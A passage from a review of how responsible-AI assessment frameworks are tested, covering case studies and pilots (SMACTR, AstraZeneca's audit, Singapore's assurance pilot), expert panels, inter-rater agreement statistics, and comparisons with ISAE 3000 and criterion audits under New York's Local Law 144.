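In this invented example, the estimated effect is 18 − 10 = 8 points. Looking only at the adopters would have given 18 points, more than double that estimate. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the framework, which is doubtful if the adopters were also hiring more safety staff. Figures from several earlier years would help researchers check whether the two groups had been changing by similar amounts.

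### Cost, changing tools and disputed outcomes

If each assessment cost $50,000, the 165 in the framework group would cost more than $8 million, not counting the inspectors' pay. Berman and colleagues accept that developers of responsible AI tools rarely have the money, and that too much emphasis on evaluation could discourage new ideas. They point to fields that share the burden of evaluation. The World Bank has funds for evaluating development programmes, and the US Department of Education runs the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews studies of teaching methods against a common standard. These examples show that large evaluations are possible when a public body wants them, but a private company can still refuse to give researchers access.

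Another objection to trials is that they assume a fixed treatment, whereas AI tools and the teams that use them change constantly. Berman and colleagues reply that researchers run trials in schools even though pupils switch classes, teachers go on strike and governments change the rules. This reply is fairly convincing for a set of interview questions, which its designers could leave unchanged for a year. It is weaker for software that tests the newest models, because the result may be out of date by the time it appears. For much the same reason, Kuehnert and colleagues want developers to keep monitoring their tools after the first validation.

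People also disagree about what counts as a better system. The supermarket's applicants might care most about getting an explanation, while its lawyers care about the selection ratio. Educators have long had a similar argument about test scores, which can measure how good pupils are at taking tests. Berman and colleagues borrow an idea from that debate and suggest recording both the effects a tool's designers predicted and those they didn't, and noting which are desirable. An assessor's questions about fairness might lead the supermarket to test its software more thoroughly, as the designers hoped, but might also lead it to stop recording applicants' ethnicity so that nobody could calculate an unfavourable selection ratio. Berman and colleagues also suggest that affected people should help decide what counts as success.

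Medicine and education are imperfect models, and both have had trouble reproducing their results. One partial remedy is to register hypotheses before collecting data, as Cowgill and colleagues did, so that researchers can't choose the most flattering outcome afterwards. Where a trial is impossible, Berman and colleagues would settle for closely observing teams at work to learn which conditions seem to go with effective use. Such a study can't establish that a framework caused an improvement, but before anyone spends $8 million on a trial, it might show that assessors' reports go unread unless a senior manager has to answer them.

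## Testing frameworks through case studies and pilots

Without randomised trials, most of the evidence about end-to-end frameworks comes from case studies, in which someone applies a framework to one or more systems and describes what happened. A case study can show that an assessment is possible, roughly what it costs and what sorts of problems it finds. How much it reveals about the framework depends largely on whether any possible result would have counted as a failure.

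### Invented cases

Raji and colleagues tried out SMACTR on two hypothetical client projects, a smile-triggered photo booth and a child abuse screening tool. They set both at Company X, an imaginary large software consultancy with five AI principles. They modelled the screening tool on real systems that other researchers had studied. For the photo booth, they published a worked example with templates for most of the audit's documents.

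In the story, the auditors realise that the booth could exclude autistic people and people from cultures with different customs about smiling. But the worked example contains no experimental results or interview transcripts.

The imaginary detector in Raji and colleagues' case study is trained on CelebA, a real collection of celebrity photos. The paper describes the collection as 85.8% darker-skinned and 14.2% lighter-skinned, but these figures are almost certainly reversed. Company X plans to improve the detector by adding faces from underrepresented groups, so an engineer who trusted the figures would add more light-skinned faces. Because the case is invented, nobody had to open the dataset, but a real audit would probably have exposed the mistake, which is obvious from the photos.

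The SMACTR exercise could have failed only if its documents didn't fit together, for example if one stage needed information that no earlier stage produced. It is a useful guide for people who want to try SMACTR, but it can't show whether a real product team would hand over its documents or whether the auditors would spot a problem that nobody had written into the scenario.

### Retrospective cases

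Kim and colleagues tried their framework on two real systems. Two researchers from the team that designed it conducted interviews of one to two hours each.

| | Document-tagging tool | Housing allocation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Private firm with over 1,000 employees | Public agency with over 1,000 employees |
| State of the system | The firm had already abandoned it | In testing and validation |
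| People interviewed | Four: a leader, a designer, a developer, and a developer who was also a deployer | Seven: a leader, three people who were each designer, developer and deployer, and three end-users |
| Problems that came up | Pressure from leaders to use AI, little evidence of feasibility, and too little consultation with the employees who would use it | No concrete information for end-users about the model's effects, and gaps in knowledge after changes of team |

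Kim and colleagues take findings like the remark from the first pilot about "building something that no one was asking for" as early evidence that their framework can diagnose problems. The pilot was a weak test of this, because the firm already knew that the tool had failed, and a designer who had watched it fail probably needed little prompting to explain why. The framework would have done badly only if the researchers had talked to four people about a known failure and learned nothing, and a framework that criticised every system would also have passed.

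The first case also helped shape the framework. The researchers conducted the interviews before they wrote the maturity matrix, and used the gaps they heard about to help decide what to include. When they applied the matrix to the same tool, they noticed that some interview questions were missing and added them. This is a sensible way to design a framework, but it meant they were grading a system with a rubric partly based on that system. Only the housing pilot tried the framework on a system that hadn't influenced the first draft.

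The housing pilot is more informative for that reason and because the agency still had time to act. One end-user wanted to know how the model would affect people and had no way to find out. The pilot also produced some evidence against the framework. The same person found the questions so unfamiliar that they said "I don't know if I was helpful", and doubted that people who needed housing would understand them at all. The researchers didn't test this, because they interviewed no one from the impacted communities in either pilot.

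Gaps in institutional memory were also a problem. Three successive teams had worked on the housing model, and the leader interviewed about the tagging tool had joined after the value proposition stage. These gaps support Kim and colleagues' advice to start assessing early.

The pilots' largest omission was the outcome half of the framework. They did not test the 41 outcome grades because the researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation. Under the framework's own rule, both systems would have received the lowest rating because access was inadequate.

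Kim and colleagues argue that an assessment at the value proposition stage would have reduced the cost of the tagging tool's failure. That is plausible, but only if the leaders who were eager to show they were using AI had listened to the assessor.

### Live pilots

The drug company AstraZeneca published ethics principles for its use of data and AI in November 2020, and later hired an outside auditor to check how far it had adopted them. Mökander and Floridi (2022), who did not carry out the audit themselves, studied it in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*. They followed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and went through the audit, sitting in on meetings and interviewing 18 people.

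The auditors reviewed the company's overall governance and looked more closely at selected projects, using interviews and documents. They didn't test any AI systems, which surprised some staff. One complained, "We are only talking about basic assumptions and the completeness of our documentation." Even so, the audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 person-hours, the equivalent of three or four people working full-time.

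Mökander and Floridi's account of the AstraZeneca audit is more convincing because it includes several things that went wrong. The company had no complete list of its AI systems, partly because staff disagreed about what counted as AI. One manager said their team did no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with standard statistics. The auditors therefore relied on the business to suggest projects for closer examination, so a manager could have kept quiet about a worrying one. During the audit, parts of the company still didn't know about the document that explained how to apply the principles.

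Some benefits came before the audit started. Managers talked to their teams about the principles because they knew an audit was coming, and business areas set up procedures so they would have something to show. A comparison that began on the first day of the audit would miss this effect. However, one employee worried that the team was paying too much attention to the audit and not enough to its purpose.

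The case is also some evidence against relying on set questions, as Kim and colleagues' framework largely does. One auditor said the best information came "not from asking a pre-curated list of questions" but from listening and following up. An assessor can ask set questions and also follow up, but the quality of the follow-up questions will depend on the assessor.

Mökander and Floridi chose to describe the audit rather than measure its effects, so their study can't show whether any AI system improved. They disclose that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate. A companion paper by Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2024), *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, isn't an independent check, because three of its five authors worked for AstraZeneca.

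*The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), based on interviews with 34 people in seven countries, found that AI ethics audits tend to lack measures of success, strong stakeholder involvement and external reporting.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot took almost the opposite approach, using technical tests without reviewing processes. The AI Verify Foundation and its parent, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), organised the pilot. From February 2025, specialist firms tested generative AI applications from 17 organisations. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), each application had to be in use or intended for use, and the tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed it.

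Each organisation chose the risks that mattered most to it, and inaccurate answers were the most common concern. The tests varied widely. For a tool that screens job candidates, the testers compared selection rates by sex, by race and by the two combined. The combined comparison can show that a tool rejects women of one race far more often, even when its overall rates are similar for each sex and each race. For an anti-money-laundering assistant, the testers took 100 ordinary queries and introduced errors and missing values. Few organisations had much historical test data, so several testers generated realistic examples.

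The pilot is good evidence that companies will let outsiders test products already in use. It is much weaker evidence that the tests work, because the organisers "sought no access to the actual results". This rule may have encouraged companies to take part, but most of the published lessons would be the same whether all 17 applications had passed or all had failed. The organisers also wanted to lay the foundations for a market in AI assurance, and the testing firms stood to gain from one, so neither had much reason to look for evidence that testing was not worth paying for.

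They also missed a chance to compare testers. Two firms tested Changi Airport's chatbot with different methods. One mapped its responses in six areas of content safety, and the other simulated realistic conversations to look for invented answers, toxic content and needless refusals. If both firms had run the same test separately, the organisers could have seen whether the results matched. Participants later asked for this kind of consistency, which AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* summarises as "same system, two testers = same outcome".

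### Repeated use

Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested a framework, revised it and used it again. *QB4AIRA* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2023) condenses 382 questions from five existing frameworks into 293 that cover eight principles, such as fairness, privacy and accountability. The questions come in three levels of detail, for executives, managers and practitioners.

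The researchers used the questions to assess eight early-stage projects at a "national research organization", which may well be CSIRO itself. In the first round, they chose three to five questions for each principle, or 24 to 40 in total, which was at most 14% of the question bank. They had about 80 minutes to ask them, or two to three minutes per question. They returned a few months later with more detailed questions about the risks they had identified.

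Many of the problems concerned accountability. Projects hadn't properly documented who was responsible for what, or kept the records needed to trace decisions. The leader of a drug discovery project hadn't considered how agreements with universities might affect who owned the chemical formulas stored there. This was useful to discover, though a contracts lawyer might also have noticed it. The researchers rated contestability, the ability to challenge an AI system's decisions, as a fairly low risk, but projects at such an early stage had probably made few decisions for anyone to challenge, so the rating offers little reassurance.

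Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) report in *Responsible AI Question Bank* that participants sometimes found there were too many questions and that some didn't suit their project's stage. In response, the researchers linked the questions to stages of development, and the revised bank has 245 questions. The trial was therefore able to reveal at least one kind of problem, but the evidence that the questions work is weaker. The researchers say the second round confirmed that the bank highlights critical risks, but the same team had gone back to the same projects, and nobody had established beforehand what the real risks were.

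The researchers then adapted 42 questions from the question bank for investors who want to judge how responsibly a company uses AI. The project lasted a year and involved 28 companies. Investors and industry specialists asked for plainer wording and guidance on judging a company's answers. The researchers provided both, but they haven't yet written guidance for the whole bank.

As evidence of the investor framework's impact, Lee and colleagues report over 1,000 downloads of the project's final report in the first week and around 100 of the toolkit. Downloads show interest, but they don't show whether anyone used the toolkit. Investors could also misread some measures, such as the number of AI incidents a company has reported to outsiders. A high number could mean that the company's products are dangerous or that it is unusually honest. Researchers could learn which by watching investors use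 the toolkit on real companies and checking their conclusions.

*An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel et al., 2025) describes assessments at one multinational, presumably the luxury goods group LVMH, where five of the nine authors worked. The company had more than 50 business units, each largely free to run its own AI projects. From June 2024 to May 2025, Stanford University researchers and company staff assessed algorithms in successive batches.

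The company chose the algorithms and prioritized those that were high-risk or in frequent use, such as product recommendations and sales forecasts. Comparing business units allowed the researchers to see problems that assessing one system would probably have missed. The group had a charter of AI principles, but each unit interpreted it differently. Some units measured fairness, while others looked only at performance. Teams had plenty of software tools but often didn't know which measures suited their project. There was often no single route for raising concerns about a high-risk system, and units didn't reliably share what they learned when something went wrong.

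Partway through, the team began asking for written answers first and used interviews to follow up. This let more people take part, but any difference between the early and late batches could be due to the change in method. Written answers also give people time to tidy up their account. The researchers had no direct access to code or data and didn't measure how well the algorithms performed.

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues advise presenting this kind of assessment as a learning exercise, because people become defensive when they feel judged. That is probably good advice for getting honest answers, but it also makes it harder to say what would have counted as a bad result. They end by proposing a framework for dividing responsibility between a central office and local units. The idea came from the case study, so another company would have to try the framework before anyone could say that it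 works.

Singapore's pilot also has a successor, which began in July 2025 and was still running in May 2026, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Participants have used IMDA's Starter Kit, a set of voluntary testing guidelines, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance* (2025), an event page. The kit's first version covered invented answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack. Shared guidelines should make results easier to compare than they were when each firm designed its own tests. New participants show demand for testing, but testers would have to repeat the same tests on the same applications to find out whether those applications improve.

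### Designing a more informative case study

Researchers should choose their cases before they know the results, and report every case. If a team tries a framework on ten systems and publishes only the two most interesting assessments, readers will think it works better than it does. The company shouldn't choose the cases alone. The fairest method is to pick systems at random from a complete list, which AstraZeneca didn't have. Giving priority to high-risk systems, as the multinational did, is a reasonable alternative if the company is honest about which systems are high-risk.

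Assessors should be independent of both the company and the framework. The researchers in Kim and colleagues' study came from outside the two organisations, but they knew what each question was supposed to mean because their team had written it. They could make up for a vague instruction without noticing that it was vague. A more informative test would give the published materials, with no further help, to a trained assessor who had never met the designers.

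It also helps to test a framework on finished projects whose outcomes are known to the researchers but not to the assessors. Suppose researchers collect the records of ten systems, five of which failed after launch and five of which worked well. They remove everything written after launch, tell the assessors that five systems failed, and ask them to use the framework to identify which. There are 252 ways to choose five systems from ten, so someone who guessed would have a 1 in 252 chance of getting all five right. The chance of getting at least four right would be 26 in 252, or about 10%, so identifying four of the five would be encouraging but not conclusive.

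A framework that flagged every system would do no better than guessing in this test. The main drawback is that the assessors couldn't interview anyone who knew the outcome. Researchers could partly address this by using recordings of interviews from before launch, if any exist.

A good case study would also compare the framework with the company's usual review. The company's reviewers could list the problems they see before the outside assessors begin. If the reviewers find eight problems and the assessors find 12, with seven on both lists, the assessors have found five new problems and missed one. If the assessment took 400 hours, that is 80 hours for each new problem, which could be worthwhile for a system that allocates housing but not for one that tags documents. Such a comparison might also have shown whether AstraZeneca's 2,000 hours produced much that its own staff didn't already know.

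Finally, someone should return to the organisation after six months or a year to check whether it fixed the problems. They should look for evidence, such as new test results or a changed form, because staff may say a problem is fixed when they have only discussed it. They should also ask what has gone wrong since the assessment, which is often the best way to learn what the assessors missed in a system that is still in use.

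A return visit to the housing agency, with only a few more interviews, could establish whether end-users ever got information about the model's effects. Even if they had, the assessment might not be the reason. But if they got none and nobody at the agency could remember the recommendation, it would be fairly clear that the assessment hadn't solved the problem.

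## Testing frameworks with practitioners and experts

Designers ask practitioners and specialists what they think of a framework, either alongside a pilot or instead of one. They do this because an expert can often spare an hour, while a pilot needs a company's cooperation for weeks or months.

| Method | What participants do | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-structured interview | Answer prepared questions, with follow-ups | What each person expects of the framework, and why |
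| Heuristic evaluation | Separately inspect the framework against a list of design principles and note every violation | Which flaws specialists can see before anyone uses it |
| Workshop | Discuss or revise the framework as a group | What the group wants changed |
| Rating scale | Score statements about the framework, often from 1 to 7 | Which framework people prefer, if they score more than one |
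| Delphi panel | Score separately, learn the others' reasons, then score again | Where experts still disagree after hearing each other out |

Workshops work well for early design. For example, practitioners in workshops helped to rewrite Microsoft's fairness checklist. Delphi panels work well for questions that require judgement. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) suggests using one to grade AI companies' safety policies. Panellists would grade the policies in a survey, discuss their reasons in a workshop, and then have a chance to change their grades. Grades usually move closer together in the second round, but this may be because panellists defer to a confident colleague, so researchers should publish the grades from both rounds.

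Most of these methods collect predictions. They can't show that an assessor would find real problems unless the participants carry out an assessment.

### Six experts and a ten-minute presentation

Kim and colleagues interviewed six current or former practitioners in AI assurance, auditing or governance. Three came from large financial services companies, two were lawyers at a large automotive company, and one directed a non-profit. The researchers invited their own professional contacts and some industry organisations, and asked them to pass the invitation on. This is a common way to recruit scarce specialists, but people may judge a contact's work more kindly.

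Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The experts watched a presentation of about ten minutes but didn't try the framework on a system. They then answered questions about gaps in the framework, how easy it would be to learn, what errors assessors might make and whether it would improve AI systems.

Kim and colleagues describe the interviews as a heuristic evaluation, but that label is too strong because the method normally requires people to inspect the thing being evaluated. The interviewers asked detailed questions about the maturity matrix only near the end, if there was time. The mistake in the matrix's top outcome grades for consultation remained after all six interviews.

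The experts generally thought that the framework covered the right stages and roles, that its grades matched current practice, and that experienced assessors could learn it easily. One liked that it could create "a mutual understanding of what good looks like". Most knew of no public equivalent, only internal procedures and commercial tools. One said that firms like McKinsey had a similar process, but the researchers could find nothing published about it.

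The experts also had doubts about the framework. One said several times that it was too high-level. Another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and some wanted an "integrator" role for companies that build on someone else's model. Two experts expected few errors, but three thought errors could occur because assessors differ in skill and judgement, or don't know in advance what information they will need. One of the three said such errors could be "quite severe", depending on the system.

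These doubts deserve more weight than the praise. A short presentation is enough for an expert to notice a missing role, but not to judge whether an assessor could easily assign 82 grades. Polite interviewees also have more reason to offer vague approval than to invent a specific flaw.

The most discouraging comment came from one of the automotive lawyers, who could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to third-party assurance, arguing that internal teams know the business and the system better. This is too pessimistic as a general prediction. AstraZeneca and the organisations in Singapore's pilot all let outsiders assess them, although none of those assessments covered both process and outcomes, which Kim and colleagues want assurance to do.

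### What six opinions can rule out

Suppose that researchers draw six experts at random and none of them sees a particular flaw. If a share *p* of all experts would see it, the chance that all six miss it is (1 − *p*)⁶. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest share that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

So up to 39% of all experts could still see the flaw. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 29 experts. Kim and colleagues did not choose their six experts at random, so the true limit is higher than 39%, and there is no simple formula for how much higher.

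Six people are more useful for finding flaws than for ruling them out. If each has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw, which might be realistic for a missing role, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. Each might have only a 5% chance of noticing a wrong word deep in the matrix, which the experts may never have read, and the chance that at least one notices would then be 26%.

### Twelve specialists and a score out of seven

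Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Responsible AI*, evaluated PRAIG, a high-level framework for managing the tension between profiting from AI and using it responsibly. Its suggestions include alternating the emphasis between the two over time and applying stricter controls to riskier uses. A panel of four academics, four practitioners and four policymakers scored it from 1 to 7 on several questions about each of five qualities. The average scores were 5.4 for practical utility, 5.6 for construct validity (whether its concepts capture what they are meant to), 5.7 for advantage over other frameworks, 5.8 for content validity (whether it covers the subject) and 6.1 for internal consistency.

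Jafari and colleagues call this "strong support", but a 5.4 is hard to interpret because the panel didn't score a rival framework on the same scale. If the same 12 people had given NIST's risk management framework 5.9 for practical utility, PRAIG's 5.4 would be a reason to use NIST's. The panel did rate comparative advantage as one of the five qualities, but a specialist could do that from a vague memory of other frameworks. The researchers also didn't say in advance what score would count as a failure.

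The quality that scored highest also has a problem. PRAIG depends on the idea that the tension between value and risk is a paradox and not an ordinary trade-off. The paper defines a paradox by three formal conditions: some choices bring both more value and more risk, value and risk affect each other, and no choice gives the most value with the least risk. But all three are also true of ordinary trade-offs, such as speed against safety when driving. A panel looking hard for inconsistencies might have been expected to object.

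In a better test, the panel would score several frameworks with the names removed, including one the researchers had deliberately weakened, perhaps by deleting the monitoring stage. If the weakened version also averaged 5.5, the scores would mean very little. Jafari and colleagues accept that their validation is preliminary and that PRAIG still needs large-scale testing.

### Practitioners who used a tool themselves

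In some recent studies, practitioners use the tools themselves. In *PASTA*, Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026) tested a tool that checks AI systems against five laws and bills, including the EU AI Act. The user describes a system in an extended model card, and a language model checks the description for possible violations and suggests changes. Twelve practitioners tried the tool on AI systems they had worked on. They took 28 minutes on average to complete the card and found the process demanding but useful for thinking about their system's design.

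The study is good evidence that developers can use PASTA without a lawyer. It is weaker evidence about companies, because ten of the 12 participants had systems from research projects and only one had a system from an industry job. Participants were very confident that they could identify the legal risks in their reports, but their confidence is a poor measure of whether the reports were right.

Yang and colleagues checked that separately by paying three lawyers to score 324 pairs of a model card section and an article of a law. On a scale from 0 to 5, PASTA's violation scores were within one point of the lawyers' median for 94% of pairs. However, most pairs showed little or no violation, so a tool that nearly always scored pairs 0 would also have done well. PASTA tended to underestimate the serious violations, which a company most needs to know about.

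*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) studied a tool that uses AI to help people search for failures in a shopping assistant. Its participants included four industry practitioners with relevant duties, such as maintaining red-teaming procedures and judging the severity of reported failures. All four worked at or with the same e-commerce platform, so they may share habits that are not found at other companies.

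Both tools cover only part of an assessment. Neither study tested an end-to-end framework by observing independent assessors use it from the first interview to the final report.

*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) used a language model in place of practitioners. The model played four roles at a lender, from senior executive to the person responsible for the system, and applied NIST's framework to difficult situations, such as an apparent disparity in lending between racial or other groups. A language model also scored the 120 responses. The simulated staff generally understood their roles and could turn the framework into tasks, but they had more trouble getting those tasks to someone with the authority to make changes. The framework also suited a simple credit-risk model better than an AI assistant that underwriters use throughout their work.

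Using a language model to play staff roles is an easy way to find weak points before interviewing anyone, and Simons and Broniatowski say they aren't predicting how real staff would behave. A language model can be expected to write fluently about governance in any role it is given, but the simulation leaves out the deadline pressure and resentment of extra work that could affect real staff.

### Whether two assessors would agree

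Any framework that produces grades needs to give similar grades whoever applies it. If one assessor rates the supermarket's hiring software 2 and another rates it 4, the grade depends more on the assessor than on the software, so it tells a buyer little. A company could also shop around for a lenient assessor.

The simplest measure is the percentage of grades on which two assessors agree, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it, as Krippendorff's alpha does, with 0 again meaning chance and 1 perfect agreement:

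κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that two assessors grade 20 items and agree on 14, or 70%. From how often each of them uses each grade, chance alone predicts 35% agreement. Then:

κ = (0.70 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.54

Because the estimate is based on only 20 items, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.85. Using all 82 grades in Kim and colleagues' matrix would narrow this range to about 0.4 to 0.7.

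Software engineers have studied this problem since the 1990s, when the SPICE Trials tested a draft international standard for assessing how organisations develop software. Assessors graded each practice on a four-point scale, much like the one in the maturity matrix. El Emam collected 70 kappa values from these trials in *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies*. The median was 0.62, a quarter were below 0.44, and a quarter were above 0.78. The invented assessors' kappa of 0.54 would be in the lower half, even though the SPICE assessors were using a draft standard.

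Low agreement can come from assessor bias as well as vague wording. In an earlier study from the trials, El Emam, Briand and Smith found that six of 15 processes fell short of their minimum for agreement. In three of the six, the cause was a consistent bias by either the internal or the external assessor, which clearer grade descriptions might not have fixed.

Nobody appears to have published such a test of Kim and colleagues' framework. Two of the researchers worked on the pilots, so with little extra work they could have graded each system separately and reported how often their grades matched. They compared the themes they found in three interview transcripts and reached substantial agreement, but this doesn't show whether they would grade systems alike.

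Other graded assessments of AI have produced mixed results. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), two assessors scored 15 security controls from 0 to 3 in each of two open-source projects. The assessors agreed exactly on 18 of the 30 scores (kappa = 0.41). They differed most where a project's documents described a practice that its files did not clearly confirm. The framework's software always produces the same result from the same scores, but people still have to assign the scores.

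Of the 12 disagreements between Huang and colleagues' assessors, 11 were by a single point, and versions of kappa that give credit for near misses rise to 0.58 or 0.73. Such small differences matter less if the final result is some kind of average than under Kim and colleagues' rule, in which the lowest grade decides the rating. In seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave the lowest possible score and the other gave a higher one.

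Agreement was worse in *MedSkillAudit* (2026), in which two experts graded how ready 75 add-on skills for medical research agents were for release. They gave the same grade to only 37% of the skills. Agreement was higher on yes-or-no questions. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), pairs of researchers decided whether ten AI developers met each of 100 transparency indicators, and they agreed 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. Agreement rose to 89% in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Splitting a vague grade into several yes-or-no questions might therefore improve agreement, though it would lengthen an already long matrix.

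In most of these studies, both raters had the same evidence. Real assessors choose whom to interview and which files to open, and these choices may affect the result more than how they grade. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) had panels of AI judges assign maturity levels to AI agents. When a new panel saw the same files, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same. When the panel changed and, in most cases, the selection of files did too, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same. No human graded the agents, so human assessors might agree more or less often. But they face the same problem when they read different minutes or interview different engineers.

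In a full test, two teams would assess the same system independently. El Emam warns that this is expensive, and that staff may learn from the first team's questions what the second team wants to hear. A reasonable first step would be to have two assessors attend the same interviews and grade separately before discussing anything. If they often disagreed even then, the larger test would not be worth paying for.

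Many projects instead settle differences through discussion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 companies on 65 criteria. One researcher scored each criterion first, and others reviewed the scores until few disagreements remained. The paper gives the reasons for every score, so readers can challenge them. But a reviewer who has already seen a score of 50% may accept it even if they would have given 25% themselves, so agreement reached this way can't replace an independent second score.

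### The people nobody asked

Experts in AI governance tend to believe in its value, but other practitioners may not. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an organisation with a supportive governance team, training materials and well-structured procedures, where most practitioners outside that team still ignored responsible AI work or treated it as paperwork. When researchers who had sat in on several project meetings asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". Assessors will have to interview people like this, and a framework tested only with willing specialists may not help them get useful answers.

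End-users and impacted communities are missing too. Kim and colleagues' six experts were all professionals in the field, and PRAIG's panel consisted of academics, practitioners and policymakers. Some of them may have considered the public's interests, but their work doesn't give them the experience of being turned down for housing by a system they can't see.

The questions also favoured a professional's view. Kim and colleagues asked whether the framework included all the major stakeholders. An expert could reasonably say yes, because "impacted communities" is one of the six roles. Someone who had applied for housing help might point out that the protocol has only two main questions for people like her, and that neither would let her explain what went wrong.

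Kim and colleagues suggest interviewing impacted communities in future. Researchers could pay a dozen housing applicants to answer the two questions and then explain in their own words what each question meant. They could also ask the applicants what they fear from the system before showing them the framework, then check how many of those fears the maturity matrix covers. Finally, they could give the applicants a sample report and ask what they would do with it. If hardly any of them could use it to question a decision, the designers would have found a problem that consulting more governance experts would probably not reveal.

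## Comparing frameworks with audit and management standards

A researcher can compare a framework with an established standard by reading both documents and listing what the framework lacks, without needing a company willing to take part or a panel of experts. Audit standards cover how an independent assessor reaches and reports a conclusion, while management standards cover how an organisation runs its AI work.

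### ISAE 3000

The IAASB, which writes international auditing standards, also publishes *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard for accountants examining things other than past financial results. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) sets out the standard's five roles and recommends it for AI.

The supermarket chain would be the responsible party because it owns the hiring process. Its data team, which calculates the selection rates, would be the "measurer or evaluator". The engaging party, which commissions the work, could be the chain or a regulator. The practitioner is the assessor, who must be independent of the chain. The intended users are the people who rely on the report, such as a regulator or a trade union.

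The practitioner judges the hiring process against criteria that must pass five tests. Ciferi, a guide to the standard, defines each test in one line. The examples of failing criteria here are invented.

| Test | What the criterion must do | A criterion that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Help users make a decision | The software scores an application in under a second |
| Completeness | Leave out nothing that matters | The model recommends each group at a similar rate (this ignores what recruiters do next) |
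| Reliability | Let assessors reach reasonably consistent results | The team consulted enough people |
| Neutrality | Avoid biasing the conclusion | Selection rates stay within a limit the chain chose after seeing its results |
| Understandability | Mean much the same to every reader | The software follows best practice |

The claim "the software is fair" would fail at least two of these tests. An assessor could check a more specific claim, such as "over the past year, recruiters invited each group at a rate of at least 80% of the highest group's". People could still dispute the 80% threshold, but they would know what the assessor had checked.

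Assessors can normally presume that criteria are suitable when a recognised body has issued them. But most AI criteria are still written for a particular engagement, so the assessor has to justify them.

The assessor also needs "sufficient appropriate evidence", meaning enough relevant and reliable evidence. The chain's own summary of its invitations is weaker evidence than a sample of application forms that the assessor has matched to recruiters' decisions.

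The amount of evidence an assessor needs depends on the level of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the assessor gives a positive opinion, such as "the invitation rates met the criterion". With limited assurance, the assessor does less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest the rates were wrong. A buyer who confuses the two could mistake a limited review for a thorough one.

Either level can apply to an attestation engagement, in which the assessor checks someone else's measurement of the system, or to a direct engagement, in which the assessor measures the system. Assessors must also follow ethical rules, and their firms need systems for managing quality. The IAASB (2026) has amended the standard's rules on using outside experts for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026. This could matter a good deal for AI, since an accountant will often need to hire someone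 who can test a model.

### The criterion audit

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) adapts financial auditing to AI. In its "criterion audit", an independent external auditor determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or other set of norms. The auditor must be able to give an unambiguous answer on each criterion, and the system must satisfy all of them.

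A criterion audit has four features:

- The criteria are standardised and public.
- The audit measures compliance with a particular law or standard.
- The auditors have standardised training and accreditation.
- The auditor publishes at least some of the results.

The auditor can test the system directly or verify tests the company has already done. Lam and colleagues build their procedure around verification. Verification is quicker for a company with its own internal auditors, and someone who has run a test may not be the best judge of its rigor. They accept that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping.

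The auditor first uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the system works. The company then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion before checking that the evidence is true, for example by watching staff rerun a calculation or by reading message logs. The published report shows the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. The system then receives a certificate that records whether it passed.

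Lam and colleagues apply this to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent "bias audits" of automated tools for hiring and promotion. At a minimum, the audits must compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity. Lam and colleagues derive 14 criteria from the law.

| Part of the audit | Criteria | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact analysis | 8 | Which tool and data it analysed, what counts as a positive outcome, the ratios for every group, and whether the differences are statistically significant |
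| Governance | 3 | Someone is accountable for the risk of bias, has defined duties and has carried them out |
| Risk assessment | 3 | A completed assessment identifies the risks of bias and evaluates them properly |

Lam and colleagues added the governance and risk criteria, which aren't in the law, because the ratios can mislead if nobody understands how people use the tool. In their example, a hiring tool splits candidates across several pages, and recruiters mostly contact those on the first page. An auditor who learns this from the risk assessment can ask whether the company's selection rate accounts for it.

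The same approach could have exposed the problem at the supermarket. The company has to justify what it counts as a positive outcome. If the chain counted recommendations, its ratio would be 0.90, but an auditor who insisted on counting invitations would find 0.70.

Under the added criteria, though, a company could obey the law and still fail the audit for having no one accountable for bias. Another auditor could leave those criteria out and sell an easier audit. Lam and colleagues recognise this danger, which accountants call opinion shopping, and say that little or nothing currently prevents it. The law also doesn't require a tool to pass the audit.

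All the researchers work for BABL AI, which has sold these audits since 2022, so the firm wrote the criteria it audits against. The criteria are public but not yet standardised, so the example meets only half of its own first requirement. Two of the 14 criteria may soon need rewriting because they rely on the 1978 federal employment guidelines, which the EEOC has proposed to rescind.

### How three frameworks compare

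The table applies these ideas to SMACTR, assurance cases and the framework that Kim and colleagues designed at Carnegie Mellon. The verdicts are judgements about the published methods, and a particular company could do better or worse when applying them.

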